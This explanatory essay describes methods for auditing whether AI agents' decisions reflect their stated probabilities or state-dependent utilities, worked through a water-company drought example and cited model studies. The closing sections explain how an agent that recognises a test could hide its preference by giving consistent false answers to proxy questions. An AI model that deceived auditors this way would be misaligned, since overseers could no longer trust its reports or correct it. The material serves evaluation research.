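The estimate depends on the stated probabilities matching the beliefs the model acts on. If a model that can't defer switches from ruling out to diagnosing when it reports 20 per cent, its implied cost ratio is 4. But if it actually acts on a belief of 33 per cent whenever it reports 20, the ratio is 2. Yamin and colleagues found that random noise of about 10 per cent in the probabilities changed the median ratios by at most 2.5 per cent. However, random errors largely cancel out, so this check wouldn't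 reveal the bias in the ratio if a model understated every risk.

The researchers also asked the models what costs they were using. This table shows how often each model's decision was the cheapest one available, according to the costs it reported and the costs inferred from its choices:

| Model | Reported costs | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt | Inferred costs, with the true probability in the prompt |
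|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the models' decisions, but the reported costs still did badly. Those that GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning matched its choices less than a third of the time, which is worse than picking one of the three decisions at random. The models often exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm. An auditor therefore can't find out whether a model's utility depends on the state just by asking the model.

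Telling a model which costs to use only partly worked. The inferred ratios usually moved towards the requested ones, but some stopped short, some overshot and a minority moved the wrong way. A developer who discovered an unwanted state-dependence couldn't rely on an instruction to remove it.

### Do stated probabilities fit the choices?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the same models and four conditions to test the stated probabilities themselves. The study sampled 200 cases for each condition and repeated them five times.

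One of its tests checks whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. For example, a model might give each patient in a group a 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnose only some of them. If those it diagnosed turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions contained information missing from the stated probability. Formally, the decision should be independent of the patient's true condition given the stated probability.

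The other test checks whether the probabilities guide the decisions. If they do, the model should move towards decisions that are relatively more valuable if the patient is ill as the stated risk rises. A computer searches for any set of values that would make this pattern hold, so the auditor doesn't have to know the values in advance.

Both tests allow state-dependent utility. The value of a decision can depend on whether the patient is ill, but not on the rest of the patient's description. Without that limit, whatever a model decided for each description could be explained as its preference for that description, and the tests could not rule out any behaviour. Wilder argues more generally in *do llms have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour.

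All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the independence test. To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict the patient's true condition from the stated probability, then added the model's decision as an input. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by about 5 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek, 6 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15 per cent for Llama. For DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average improvement was within the margin of error.

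Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed the second test, and six were too close to call. Only Llama's decisions about fever clearly went the wrong way.

But a model can pass both tests and still misstate its beliefs. Suppose a model always triples its odds before reporting them, so that it reports 50 per cent when it believes 25 and 75 per cent when it believes 50. The reported numbers contain the same information in the same order, so the tests give the same result as they would if the model reported its odds unchanged. An auditor who took the numbers literally would get the utilities wrong by a factor of three. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to "failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving it true.

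### Bets that contradict stated beliefs

Bets can expose a larger gap. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models $100 to bet on questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and told them the market's odds. If a model thinks an event has a 60 per cent chance and the market's odds put it at 45 per cent, it should bet that the event will happen.

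At most 79 per cent of each model's bets were on the side that its stated probability favoured, and the GPT models in the study usually bet on the other side. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain this, because in a warm-up with a fair coin, six of the seven models always picked the right side, and three of those also bet exactly the right amount.

Pal and colleagues asked the models to maximise either the expected amount of money or its expected logarithm. The models mostly chose the same sides under both instructions, so the bets weren't random either. Something other than the stated probability influenced their choices. It could have been an unstated belief, a difference in what money was worth to them in the two outcomes, or a habit such as favouring outsiders, and the bets alone can't show which.

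These models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the strongest. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They used some of a model's answers about a case to infer a single number representing its belief, then used that number to predict its other answers.

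This worked well for the most capable models. For any two cases, the predictions ordered the model's answers correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90 per cent as well as all the remaining answers combined. This fits with *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which found that reasoning models' stated beliefs correlated well with the experiments they chose to run.

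So an auditor has more reason to trust recent models' stated probabilities than Pal and colleagues' results suggest. But Smolin and Wilder set the scale of their inferred belief by assuming that it equals the stated probability on average. If a model tripled the odds in every report, the inferred odds would be tripled too.

### An audit in six steps

An auditor can combine these belief tests with the methods economists developed for people. The procedure below is built from those methods and is not an established protocol.

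Suppose an AI agent manages a water company's budget, and event E is a drought next summer. The auditor wants to know whether extra money is worth more to the agent if there is a drought.

**Fix the payoff and vary the state.** The auditor offers the agent a choice between $1 million for the company if there is a drought and some larger or smaller sum if there isn't. Each offer appears many times, in new conversations and with the options in both orders. The agent takes the drought option half of the time when the other sum is $3 million, so the auditor treats it as indifferent between 1 unit if E and 3 units if not E. At least two explanations fit:

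| | Chance of drought | Value of $1 million in a drought | Value of $1 million otherwise | Expected value of each option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It expects a drought | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| It values money more in a drought | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

**An auditor can test whether an agent's rankings and risk attitudes change with the state.** The auditor asks the agent to suppose there is a drought and choose between sums of money, then between a certain sum and a coin flip for a larger one. The agent then makes the same choices supposing there is no drought. If the answers differ, the auditor has found a state-dependent preference without needing to know what the agent believes. If they are the same, money could still be worth more to the agent in one state, as in the example of Mr Smith.

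The agent's attitude to risk also affects the calculation. Suppose the agent is indifferent between receiving $1 million if there is a drought and $3 million if there isn't. If it is also indifferent between $1 million for certain and a coin flip for $2 million, it is risk-neutral, so $3 million is worth three times as much to it as $1 million. Its choice then implies a 75 per cent chance of drought, assuming money has the same value in both states. If it needed a coin flip for $4 million instead, its utility could be the square root of the amount, and the implied chance would be 63 per cent. The auditor can avoid this problem by keeping the prize at $1 million and varying the chance of winning it. Indifference between a 10 per cent chance in a drought and a 30 per cent chance otherwise gives the same three-to-one ratio for any attitude to risk, as long as the agent maximises expected utility.

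**Stipulate the probabilities.** As in the method of prize-state lotteries, the auditor now states the chance of a drought instead of leaving the agent to judge it. This table shows the sum that the agent should require if there is no drought, in place of $1 million if there is one:

| Stated chance of drought | Equal values | Three times the value in a drought | Agent ignores the stated chance |
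|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.33 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| 50% | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| 75% | $3 million | $9 million | $3 million |

The auditor has to test the agent with more than one stated probability of drought. If the only probability used is 50 per cent, an agent that values money more in a drought gives the same answer as one that ignores the stated probability.

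Tsakas's theorem shows that an auditor can recover the agent's own belief about the state by asking about a proxy, which is something the agent has no stake in once it knows the state. Suppose droughts are more common after a particular patch of ocean has been warm in spring. In winter, the auditor asks whether the patch will be warmer than its long-run median in the coming spring, which by definition happens in half of all years.

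The agent says the chance of a warm patch is 0.6 supposing that there is a drought and 0.4 supposing that there isn't. If q is its belief in a drought, then

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.5,

so q is 0.5. This selects the second explanation. If the agent had expected a drought with probability 0.75, its answers would have averaged 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55, which doesn't match the known chance.

Tsakas also proves that once we know an agent's belief, we can rescale any utility that fits its choices to match that belief. The equal-values explanation used probabilities of 0.75 for a drought and 0.25 for no drought, but the agent's belief is 0.5 for each. We therefore multiply its utilities by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 in a drought and by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 otherwise, which makes money worth three times as much to the agent in a drought.

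Small errors matter when the proxy is only weakly related to the state:

| Answer supposing a drought | Answer supposing no drought | Inferred chance of drought | Inferred value of money in a drought, relative to no drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 3 |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 0.65 | 0.40 | 40% | 4.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 50% | 3 |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 53% | 2.6 |

An error of 0.05 can halve the estimate with the ocean proxy, but changes it by only an eighth with the stronger one.

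The calculation also assumes that the agent's probabilities are consistent with one another, which is doubtful for language models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al.) tested the rule that the proxy relies on, that an overall probability equals the weighted average of the conditional ones. The models' answers typically broke this rule by substantially more than those of a simple statistical program trained on the same medical data. An auditor should therefore use several proxies. If one implies a 50 per cent chance of drought and another implies 80 per cent, the auditor can't rely on either.

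**An auditor can repeat the test in another payoff unit.** Suppose the agent is also indifferent between 1 gigalitre of water if there is a drought and 12 gigalitres if there isn't. If water were worth the same to it in both states, this would imply that it believes the chance of drought is 92 per cent, while its choices about money implied 75 per cent. The agent can't hold both beliefs, so the value of at least one of the payoffs must depend on the state. With the proxy's estimate of 50 per cent, water is worth 12 times as much to the agent in a drought, and money three times as much. If both units had implied 75 per cent, the value of each could still depend on the state, because a drought could triple both.

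**The auditor can compare the agent's answers with its consequential choices.** Models don't reliably work harder for outcomes that they say they prefer, so the auditor also needs to see what the agent does in its job. For example, the agent might receive a trusted forecast of a 50 per cent chance of drought and have to choose between two contracts. One pays the company $1 million only if there is a drought, and the other pays $2 million only if there isn't. An agent that values money equally in both states should choose the $2 million contract. An agent that values it three times as much in a drought should choose the $1 million contract, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.5 × 2.

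A state-dependent preference isn't necessarily a fault. If the company needs money more in a drought, the agent is right to act as though it does. The auditor therefore has to compare the factor of three with what the company wants.

### Wording effects

A change of wording can look like a change of preference. Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision in three ways. They told the model to act if the probability was above a threshold, gave it the penalties for the two possible mistakes, or offered it a bet. For example, a threshold of one third is equivalent to a penalty for a missed event that is twice the penalty for a false alarm, and to a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't.

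Weaker models treated these versions differently, and often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined closely. They are therefore a greater concern when auditing a small model than a leading one.

The reluctance to bet could mean that points are worth less to a model if the event happens. It could also mean that the model dislikes risk, as Smolin and Wilder suggest, or just the word "bet". An auditor can separate state-dependence from the other two by reversing the bet. If points are worth half as much to the model when the event happens, it should be reluctant to bet on the event but eager to bet against it:

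| | Probability of the event needed to bet on it | Probability of no event needed to bet against it |
|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 33% | 33% |
| Points worth half as much if the event happens | 50% | 20% |
| Dislike of betting or risk, for example | 50% | 50% |

A model's answer also depends on the reasoning it writes first. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers on the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If an auditor asks about the drought in one conversation and offers bets in another, the agent may have a different belief in each. Averaging over many conversations would help, as would starting both questions from the same piece of reasoning.

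Asking both questions in one conversation carries a different risk, because an agent that has just bet on a drought might then raise its estimate of the chance of one. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's confidence partly reflects its commitment to an answer. Long conversations are also a problem. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models updated their beliefs nearly as Bayes' rule requires early in a game, but did worse as the game went on.

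### Disbelief in stipulated probabilities

An agent told that a drought has a 50 per cent chance might still rely partly on its own estimate. Suppose it values money equally in both states and believes the chance is 75 per cent. If it moves only halfway towards each stated chance (on a logarithmic scale of odds), it will require $1 million, $1.7 million and $3 million when the auditor states 25, 50 and 75 per cent. From the middle answer alone, the auditor could wrongly infer that money is worth 1.7 times as much to the agent in a drought. But the auditor can detect that the agent is not fully accepting the stated chances, because its answers triple from the lowest chance to the highest when they should increase ninefold.

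The diagnosis experiments suggest that models use the probabilities they receive. When the prompt included the true probability, a single set of costs explained the decisions of GPT-5 with high reasoning and of DeepSeek almost perfectly. These costs differed from the ones that had explained their earlier decisions. The models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen.

Yamin and colleagues predicted how much the true probabilities would improve each model's decisions if its costs stayed the same. These predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements, compared with 0.75 for predictions that used the costs estimated after the change. Stating a probability had therefore changed the models' apparent preferences as well as their information.

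This is a serious difficulty for the third step of the audit, which assumes that a stated probability replaces the agent's belief and doesn't change its utility. The auditor can check this assumption by telling the agent the same probability it has already given. If the agent says 50 per cent, then reading "50 per cent" shouldn't change its choices. If the sum it requires drops from $3 million to $2 million, stating the number has itself had an effect. The proxy provides a separate check because it doesn't require the auditor to state the chance of a drought.

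### Payoffs that the model does not care about

The agent may not care about the money at stake. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that heavy penalties for mistakes hardly affected whether models answered questions or abstained. The models kept answering, even though their own confidence was a useful guide to when they should abstain, and they lost far more than they would have by abstaining when unsure.

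An agent that just picks the larger of the two numbers in every question could pass the audit by accident. It will switch when both amounts are $1 million, which suggests that it gives a drought a 50 per cent chance and values money equally in both states. The auditor could expose it by stating different probabilities, since it would still switch at $1 million when told that the chance of a drought was 25 or 75 per cent.

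The proxy step has a related weakness, because a scoring rule gives an agent a reason to be accurate only if it wants the payment. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, adding such a rule to the prompt changed the probabilities reported by GPT-5 and DeepSeek about as little as repeating the question did, but changed Llama's much more. GPT-5 and DeepSeek may already have been reporting honestly, or they may have ignored the rule. In either case, the payment gives the auditor little extra assurance.

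### Recognising the test

Many audits are openly presented as tests. In one betting prompt, Pal and colleagues told the models that the exercise was for research and that "no real money is being exchanged". A model that took this literally had nothing to gain from betting in line with its beliefs.

Doubt about whether the payoffs are real doesn't always distort the result. If the water company's agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that any payment will be made, this reduces the value of both options by the same proportion, and it will still be indifferent between 1 unit and 3. The trouble starts when its doubts depend on the state. Suppose it finds a drought bonus suspicious, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of being paid if there is a drought and a 90 per cent chance if there isn't. It believes a drought has a 50 per cent chance and values money three times as much in one,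 so $1 million in a drought is worth

0.5 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.45,

and $1 million otherwise is worth

0.5 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.45.

The agent is now indifferent between equal sums. Its answers about the ocean haven't changed, because within each state the same doubt applies to every payment. The auditor will correctly infer a belief of 50 per cent, but wrongly conclude that money is worth the same to the agent in both states.

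An agent could also hide its preference on purpose. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent, and the proxy can't either. If the agent answered 0.6 and 0.2 about the ocean instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the auditor would infer a 75 per cent chance of drought and find nothing unusual about its choice between 1 and 3 units. Several proxies would make the preference harder to hide, because the false answers would all have to imply the same 75 per cent.

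The auditor could instead examine contracts the agent chose in its ordinary work, when it had no reason to suspect a test. But unless those contracts came with forecasts the agent is known to have believed, the auditor can infer only the product of the agent's probability and utility for each state.
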